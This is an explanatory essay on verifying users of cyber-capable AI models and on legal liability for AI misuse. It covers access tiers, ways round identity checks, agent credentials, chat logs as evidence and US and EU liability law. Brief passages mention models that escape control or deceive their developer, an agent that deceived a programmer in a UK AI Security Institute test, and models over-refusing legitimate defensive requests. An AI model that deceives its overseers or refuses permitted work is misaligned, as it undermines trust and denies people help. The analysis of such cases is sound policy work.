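| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned work | Specialised hacking models; the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic looks for evidence it can check independently. A testing firm can qualify through full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or through recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client document. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Companies that test their own systems must also confirm that someone with authority approves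 each test in advance. Because this is a promise about future conduct, it doesn't prove that any particular test was authorised, but Anthropic has grounds to remove a customer who breaks it.

OpenAI also runs a lighter check on developers who want API access to its more advanced models. One person submits a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it slower to open many accounts, but the check reveals little about what any account is for.

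On a smaller scale, Google invited selected organisations, professionals and charities in April 2025 to apply for research access to Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model.

### How much approval unlocks

Red access gives users a model that completes far more requests for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using such requests, including linking several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user requests a tool that decrypts a browser's saved cookies without the Mac's usual permission prompt. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the tool, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access.

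A professional tester might need that tool, but so might a thief who wants to take over someone's accounts. For this kind of request, the decision to grant Red access matters far more than what the user writes in the prompt. Blue access may still help with routine defensive work, which this test did not cover.

Approved users still face monitoring and limits on use. By default, Anthropic requires them to accept data retention and human review of automated flags, with exceptions for some organisations that already have zero data retention. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI also keeps some safeguards in place, and its models refuse fewer requests only after an administrator, and sometimes also the user, turns on that setting.

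However, monitoring may be less informative for this group. A request for an exploit is a warning sign from an ordinary account, but professional testers are given access so that they can make such requests. Reviewers therefore have to look for other signs, such as a target that does not belong to the tester's client, and they may need the client's contract to recognise one. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company trained the model of that name to stay within the scope a researcher sets. This should make the model less likely to attack the wrong system on its own, but it helps less if the researcher lies about the scope.

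The companies have published little evidence of how well their checks work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Neither it nor Anthropic's programme page gives the number of applicants, refusals or users later removed for abuse. The number of approvals alone doesn't show how strict the check is, because 2,000 could be most of the applicants or a small fraction of them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

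The two companies also seem to disagree about whom to trust. OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. An October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. An identity check cannot settle either question, because it only confirms who the applicant is.

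### What banks' experience suggests

Some researchers and governments want to make identity checks compulsory for parts of the AI industry. They draw on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed applying such rules to companies that rent out the computing power needed for the most capable models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

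Such rules would mainly affect people who need thousands of chips. They would not apply to Marek if he ran a small translation model on an office computer. A rule for chatbot companies would affect him if he used their services, but it would also affect all their other users. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 999,900 honest people would have to hand over their identity documents.

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, with mixed results. A named account gives the police a lead, and bank records help to convict people. But criminals often use accounts and companies in other people's names. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48 per cent contained no request for proper identification and 22 per cent contained no request for any identity documents. An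 AI company that relies on a business registration number also relies on the checks, however weak, of whoever registered the business.

Bank staff can also defeat the checks. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering offences in October 2024, prosecutors described a network that had moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely by depositing cash in accounts in other people's names. The network had given bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

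The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of laundered criminal money. This figure does not measure the effect of identity rules alone, because nobody knows how much crime the rules deter. It does suggest that AI companies should not rely mainly on a check at sign-up to prevent misuse. Banks must also watch for suspicious transactions afterwards, and they have an advantage over chatbot companies because they can see where the money goes.

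### Credentials for agents

An identity check at sign-up is of little use to Anna if nothing links the message she receives to the account. Researchers have proposed credentials that would provide this link for AI agents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as individual aircraft have theirs. People dealing with an instance could look up information such as its safety certificates, its past incidents and whom to contact to shut it down.

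*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding proof of whom the agent is acting for. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry digitally signed statements, called tokens. A user token identifies the person, an agent token identifies and describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the person has allowed the agent to do and for how long.

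Suppose Dana has an agent write to Anna directly, and the social media service admits only agents with such credentials. The agent presents its tokens. The service checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation covers sending messages and has not expired, and stores the agent's identifier with the message. When Anna complains, the service forwards the identifier to the company that issued the delegation. That company can cancel the delegation at once, which stops the agent from using it elsewhere, and can find the account behind the agent. Anna doesn't need to learn Dana's name, but the police can obtain it through the proper legal process. Chocron and colleagues' method of planting a distinctive string would then be needed only for agents without credentials.

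The tokens would also help to distinguish what a person ordered from what an agent chose to do. If Dana authorised the agent only to answer questions from existing customers, a message to a stranger would exceed that permission. A broad permission to contact potential investors would be less informative, because an honest broker could use it too. Dana could also have the delegation issued in Marek's name.

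The arrangement also works only if websites require it, because an agent can operate an ordinary web browser and pass itself off as a person. To prevent this, a website would have to ask human visitors to prove they are human, or treat everyone without credentials as suspect.

### Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders and other ways round

A verified account is valuable to a thief because its owner has already passed the checks. The activist who used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, for example, did not have to pass any. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device. These measures make it much harder to steal access remotely, but they don't stop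 an approved user from lending a key to a friend or signing in and letting somebody else type.

Resale is a larger version of the same problem, since one approved account could serve many unapproved people. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from reselling access or passing it on to customers. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to use its models on clients' behalf, as long as the clients receive only finished work and never prompt the model. Both rules keep a known organisation responsible for what the model does. To enforce them, providers must notice when one account's traffic comes from many people, which is hard when a legitimate team of 75 shares the same access.

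Some attackers have genuine credentials. In December 2025 two Americans pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks in 2023, in which they locked victims' data and demanded payment. According to the US Justice Department, both had worked in cybersecurity. One had managed responses to break-ins and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs for victims. On paper, people with such jobs are nearly ideal applicants for a defensive tier. An identity check probably would not have kept these two out, though it could have made them easier to find afterwards.

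A refused applicant can try again. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days, which is fair to honest people who sent the wrong document. If a fraudulent applicant had a 10 per cent chance each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. Unless the applicant uses a new identity every time, the real chance should be lower, because a reviewer can compare each application with the previous ones.

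The applicant can also go to another company, which may not know about the refusal. Companies could make this harder by sharing their refusals, but then one company's mistake could exclude an honest researcher everywhere. People who run an open-weight model privately avoid the checks. Others, such as Dana, will never encounter them, because translation is not a restricted capability.

### People the checks leave out

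Independent researchers often find serious flaws in software, but OpenAI and Anthropic both limit individual applicants to the lowest tier of access. Individuals can also be refused without learning why. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant says that Anthropic's programme accepted them immediately but OpenAI's rejected them, even though they had passed the identity check. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not disclose. OpenAI's support staff cannot override such a decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

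Access also depends on location and money. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and individual applicants need both a paid plan and a hardware key. When the US government lifted export controls on Claude Mythos 5 in summer 2026, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with limited resources, but is starting in the United States. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. A hospital in a poor country may face the same attackers as one in California but have fewer staff to stop them and less chance of qualifying for the best tools.

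Identity checks also make anonymous use harder. If chatbots required identification for ordinary use, a dissident asking for help with a pamphlet would have to trust the company not to reveal her name, even if a government demanded it. Identity records can also be stolen. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which some of them had submitted to prove their age.

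Restricting the checks to the riskiest capabilities limits this harm, because most people never need to develop an exploit. Companies could also let universities or open-source foundations vouch for researchers who lack the usual documents. A sponsor may know a researcher's work better than an AI company could judge it from a passport and a selfie, and would be putting its reputation at stake. But researchers without an institution would have the most trouble finding a sponsor.

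## Who is legally responsible when a model is misused?

An identity check can give the police a person to question. Whether that person has committed a crime depends largely on their state of mind, as it does for anyone who helped, including the company that supplied the model. A civil court can order compensation without proof of a guilty mind, but victims of AI misuse often struggle to prove the other things it requires.

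### Four states of mind and one phone call

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy. To see how they differ, suppose that Leo, with help from three people, uses a commercial voice tool to clone his sister's voice. He plays their grandmother a message in which the sister seems to beg for bail money, and the grandmother sends $4,000.

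| Mental state | Person | What was in their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Leo | He wants his grandmother to believe the message and pay |
| Knowledge | A friend who makes the clone for $50 | She is practically certain that Leo will use it for fraud, but doesn't care whether he succeeds |
| Recklessness | A flatmate who lends Leo his account | He heard Leo joke about the plan, realises that he may mean it, and takes the risk |
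| Negligence | A cousin who supplies the recordings | She suspects nothing, although Leo tried a similar trick last year and a reasonable person would have been suspicious |

Fraud ordinarily requires an intent to defraud, so Leo is guilty, and the flatmate and the cousin probably are not. If somebody had died, they might be guilty too, because recklessness or negligence can be enough for some homicide offences.

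The friend's liability is harder to establish. To convict her as Leo's accomplice, prosecutors in most US courts would have to show that she wanted the fraud to succeed, and she can say she only wanted her $50. That would be much harder to believe if she took a share of the proceeds. New York fills part of this gap with a separate offence, criminal facilitation, which covers people who provide the means for a crime while believing they are probably helping a criminal. She also can't count on protecting herself by telling Leo not to explain what the clone is for. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for lawyers, explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts.

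The voice tool makes no difference to Leo's own guilt. Just Security compares it with a human accomplice, whose help would not reduce the main offender's responsibility.

### What a chat log can prove

If Leo asked the tool to make his sister sound frightened "so that Gran pays before she calls her", the log is close to a confession. If he asked only for a frightened woman who needs bail, the log alone doesn't establish that he meant to deceive anyone, because he might have been writing a radio play.

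Prosecutors in Los Angeles faced this kind of ambiguity when they used Jonathan Rinderknecht's ChatGPT history as evidence of his state of mind. On 20 November 2026 a federal jury convicted him of lighting a fire on New Year's Day 2025 that smouldered underground for a week and then flared up as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. He had not used a model to start it. According to Ding (2026), in *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*, he asked the chatbot while calling the emergency services, "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of your cigarettes?"

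The prosecution presented the question as part of an alibi he was building. But a smoker who had just dropped a cigarette might ask the same thing, and an accidental fire would normally be carelessness, not arson. The question shows that he was thinking about blame, but not which of the four mental states he had been in a few minutes earlier.

His chats played a larger part in the first trial, in June. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that jurors heard that, months before the fire, he had repeatedly asked for pictures of a burning city and cursed at the chatbot when it called the scenes too violent. An agent also testified that, shortly after investigators served a search warrant, the defendant had asked ChatGPT how to delete video messages, according to *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026).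 That jury deadlocked, with ten of its twelve members favouring acquittal.

At the retrial, prosecutors said less about Rinderknecht's resentment of the rich and concentrated on evidence that placed him at the scene. Paoletto (2026), in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*, reports that Rinderknecht's phone location data put him within feet of the growing fire, although he had told investigators otherwise. One juror told Ding that the strongest evidence was Rinderknecht's own testimony, because he said that he had been on the hill and had seen no fire or fireworks, and nobody else had been there. Two juries can differ for many reasons, so the different result doesn't show how much the chats mattered. But the chats could only suggest a motive, and the prosecution needed the phone and the cameras to connect him with the act.

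Logs are more damaging when the user describes something that has already happened. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, consulted ChatGPT after damaging 17 vehicles. He later pleaded guilty and received probation, according to Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026). Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports that police allege a man had a chatbot write code and coach him for the breach. If the allegation is true, the log may show each step in order, which few other kinds of evidence do.

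Court cases involving chatbot logs are still uncommon in public records. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post review that found such logs in 12 cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because police don't have to present everything they collect.

Defendants have tried to keep their chats out of court by comparing the chatbot to a lawyer. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of fraud, had asked Claude about his defence. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that the protections for legal advice and trial preparation did not cover the exchanges, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The Next Web (2026) describes the decision as the first of its kind in the United States, though AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that *Warner v. Gilbarco*,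 issued the same day, reached the opposite conclusion. Users cannot rely on either outcome until higher courts settle the question.

### When a request becomes an attempt

Suppose the police learn of Leo's plan before he calls. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and conduct that goes far enough towards it. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose, while English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory.

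A request for a cloned voice would probably fail both tests, because it comes early and people also clone voices for audiobooks, dubbing and patients who are losing their speech. The case against Leo becomes stronger as he writes the bail script, looks up his grandmother's bank and buys a phone card in a false name, and it is very strong once he dials. If the tool refuses his request and he gives up, the log may show a bad intention but no attempt.

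He also hasn't conspired with the chatbot, since a conspiracy is an agreement between people. US wire fraud law applies at an earlier stage than the law of attempt, because it covers anyone who devises a scheme to defraud and sends an electronic communication to advance it, even if nobody pays. A prosecutor could argue that the prompt was such a communication, but she would still need evidence of the scheme, which a neutral prompt doesn't provide.

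Legislatures can avoid the problem by making it a crime to create certain material. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, observes that EU law does this for child sexual abuse material, including artificial images, but most other content offences require someone to distribute the material. For the few offences that cover creation itself, the prompt and the output can provide most of the prosecution's evidence.

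### Why companies are hard to convict

Just Security explains that aiding a crime normally requires a deliberate act of assistance and the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. The company behind the voice tool is therefore not an accomplice merely because it did more than the flatmate to make the fraud possible, or because it may know in general that some customers are swindlers.

Two American prosecutions suggest when a company might be held responsible for its customers' crimes. Backpage, a classified advertising website, carried many advertisements for prostitution. Its staff edited them to remove explicit offers of sex for money, coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and tried to capture the market when a competitor left it. Two company officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated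 warnings from officials. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

Just Security draws three considerations from the comparison: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. A voice company that gives Leo the same service as an audiobook publisher resembles FedEx. If its support staff told him how to word a request to get past the fraud filter, it would look much more like Backpage. These considerations are inferred from two cases, and the government never explained why it dropped the one against FedEx, so they suggest how prosecutors may think but do not amount to a legal test.

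In a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing generic services that terrorists also used. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that developers of "neutral tools" should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. He was speaking about digital assets but described the law as technology neutral. A later official could take a different position.

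Prosecutors could instead charge a developer with a crime of its own, based on recklessness. Indiana tried this against Ford after three people died when a Pinto with a known fuel tank flaw caught fire, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company.

Just Security suggests that an AI developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards, though it considers the present risk low. A general awareness that some customers commit fraud would not be nearly enough. A California murder case shows what a successful prosecution may require. Marjorie Knoller had seen or heard of about 30 incidents in which her two dogs threatened people or other animals, and she ignored repeated advice to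 muzzle them. After the dogs killed a neighbour, the California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering life was enough for the implied malice that murder requires.

### Malicious users, lawful suppliers

Panattoni classifies interactions between people and systems. An interaction is "malicious" if someone designs or uses the system to commit a crime, and "dangerous" if everyone supplies and operates the system lawfully but serious harm can still result. Leo's phone call is malicious on his side and dangerous on the company's, so it can lead to an easy conviction for Leo and no case against the company.

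She identifies several obstacles to punishing the lawful supplier. In most legal systems, people are criminally liable for failing to prevent harm only if they had a duty to act. Writing in late 2024, she found no such duty for AI companies in EU or US law. Causation is also hard to prove when many parties contribute. In Leo's case, these could include the model's developer, the app that deployed it, the phone network and the bank. If the model is open-weight, its developer cannot see the misuse.

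Panattoni discusses treating suppliers who purposely build tools for crime, such as apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, as accomplices of the tools' users. The EU has since acted through regulation, and from 2 December 2026 the AI Act bans systems that generate such images without the person's consent.

She suggests considering corporate criminal liability for lawful suppliers when serious harm follows from an intentional or reckless failure to meet the required standard of care. Prosecutors would not have to find one employee with a guilty mind. But the proposal needs a settled standard, which she says the field lacked, so it depends on other branches of law to define what a careful AI company does. She also accepts that fear of severe punishment could make companies restrict useful services.

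### Suing without proof of intent

In a negligence claim, the grandmother would have to show that the voice company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law recognises. She would not have to show that the company wanted her to lose money.

A US judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

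B < P × L

Suppose a voice-cloning company makes a million clones a year, and criminals use 500 of them in frauds that cost victims $4,000 each on average. The company could require the owner of each voice to read out a random sentence, at a cost of $1 per clone. If this check prevented 400 of the frauds, it would cost $1 million and save victims $1.6 million, so omitting it looks careless.

The answer changes if the check also shuts out 20,000 patients who can no longer speak and want to rebuild their voices from old recordings. If each loses the equivalent of $50, the burden rises to $2 million and exceeds the saving. The company might then have to offer patients another way to prove consent, which could cost much less. Courts seldom have such figures, but the effect on honest users still belongs in the calculation.

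The company would also blame Leo. A criminal's deliberate act can break the chain of causation, but under a widely used statement of US law it doesn't if the risk of that act is what made the company's conduct careless. A voice company would struggle to argue that impersonation was unforeseeable. AI companies have also made other kinds of misuse easier to foresee by describing them in their threat reports.

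A bigger obstacle may be that US courts often refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, which is all the grandmother suffered. Someone physically injured through the misuse of a model would usually be in a better position, but fraud is one of the most common forms of misuse.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In many US states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks, which can include misuse. The voice-consent check is a plausible alternative design. It is much harder to think of a design that would have stopped Marek, the clerk whose translated sales pitch cheated Anna, because any good translation tool would have produced the same text. A general tool is therefore not defective just because its misuse was foreseeable.

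Whether a chatbot is a product remains disputed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

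Some statutes apply directly to those who supply the tool. Since July 2024, Tennessee has allowed claims against anyone who supplies software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. This would cover a service built for impersonation but not most general voice tools. In Leo's case, the law would protect the sister whose voice he copied but not the grandmother who lost the money.

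### Platform immunity and the "autonomous AI" defence

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If Leo posted his recording on a social media site, the site could normally rely on this protection. The voice company has a weaker claim to it because its model produced the audio, and the protection doesn't extend to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

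Congress wrote the law long before generative models existed, and no Supreme Court ruling settles how it applies to them. At a hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect a model that writes new text, because the model does more than select other people's text. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it was not meant to cover generative AI. A company could answer that the user supplied the essential part. That argument is strongest when a model translates or corrects a text, as in Marek's case, and weakest when it invents something false in response to a neutral question.

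Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability and can still blame other people, so the law does not make developers liable for everything their users do. It matters most for agents. If Leo had told an agent to raise money and it had impersonated his sister without being told to, neither he nor the developer could avoid liability just by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

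A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Just Security discusses. The airline suggested that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes about fares, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its site.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Each country's law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI.

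The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has become law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. It covers products that reach the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product when deciding whether it is defective. A company's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

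The rules on evidence deal with the problem that the company usually holds the proof:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
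4. The company can try to rebut that presumption.

The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. But if the company has already deleted the relevant log, a disclosure order may produce documents about the model's design and nothing about the user.

Anna could not recover her €3,000 under these rules. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a purely financial loss. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Both exclusions would apply if a fraudster used a freely shared voice model to take a victim's money.

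### Reports that companies owe before anyone sues

Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, observe that neither European cybercrime law nor the AI Act directly addresses the criminal misuse of generative models. They compare three approaches: new criminal offences, laws that require companies to manage the risk themselves, and voluntary measures. California and New York have chosen the second approach for the most powerful models. The EU combines duties in the AI Act with a voluntary code that shows companies how to meet them.

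| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
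| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |

All three also require large developers to describe how they assess and reduce severe risks. In California and New York they must publish these descriptions, while much of the European documentation goes only to the regulator.

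Most misuse of generative models would never appear in a Californian incident report. SB 53 covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A million separate frauds of $1,000 each would add up to $1 billion, but they would not be a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed too few people to meet the threshold.

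The law also covers models that escape control and injure someone, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. The agent that deceived an outside programmer in the UK AI Security Institute's test would probably fit neither description. The European code has a lower threshold, because a signatory must report within ten days if its model was involved in a person's death. The code also covers serious harm to health or property, but one family's loss of $4,000 is unlikely to qualify.

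The federal government has tried to override state laws like these. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order cannot override a state statute, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would. Its recommendations included barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Such a law could protect developers more than Section 230 does, because the protection would not depend on who created the content.

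### Should developers pay for their users' crimes?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for making developers strictly liable for some AI harms, so that they pay even if they were not careless. He argues that a company will spend too little on safety if it keeps the profits while strangers bear the losses. Strict liability would also give the company a reason to find out which precautions work, which a regulator may not know. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

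This side's other main argument is that the company holds most of the evidence. The grandmother knows that somebody copied a voice, but the company knows how its filter works, how often it fails and which account made the recording. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the AI Liability Directive, objected to its withdrawal partly because withdrawing it would leave victims in a weak position against large companies. The new disclosure rules partly answer that objection, but only for the kinds of damage they cover.

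Opponents of holding developers liable reply that developers can't predict every use of a general tool. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wants the law to regulate applications rather than models. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, another computer scientist, argued that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, would punish developers for other people's misuse and would especially hurt open models. The objection is strong for a university laboratory that publishes a small model, but much weaker for a company that hosts the model, sees every request and charges for it.

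Liability also gives companies a reason to refuse too much. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a US appeals court reasoned that an online service liable for anything it had been warned about would tend to remove whatever people complained about. An AI company facing similar liability would probably refuse even more legitimate requests from student defenders than models already do. It would also have reason to read more chats and keep them longer, to show that it had watched for fraud.

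The severity of these drawbacks depends on the kind of liability. Strict liability for every crime would push a company to refuse anything a criminal might want. A negligence rule limited to specific, affordable precautions, such as checking that the owner of a voice has agreed, would let the company serve most honest users without having to guess what each of them intends.
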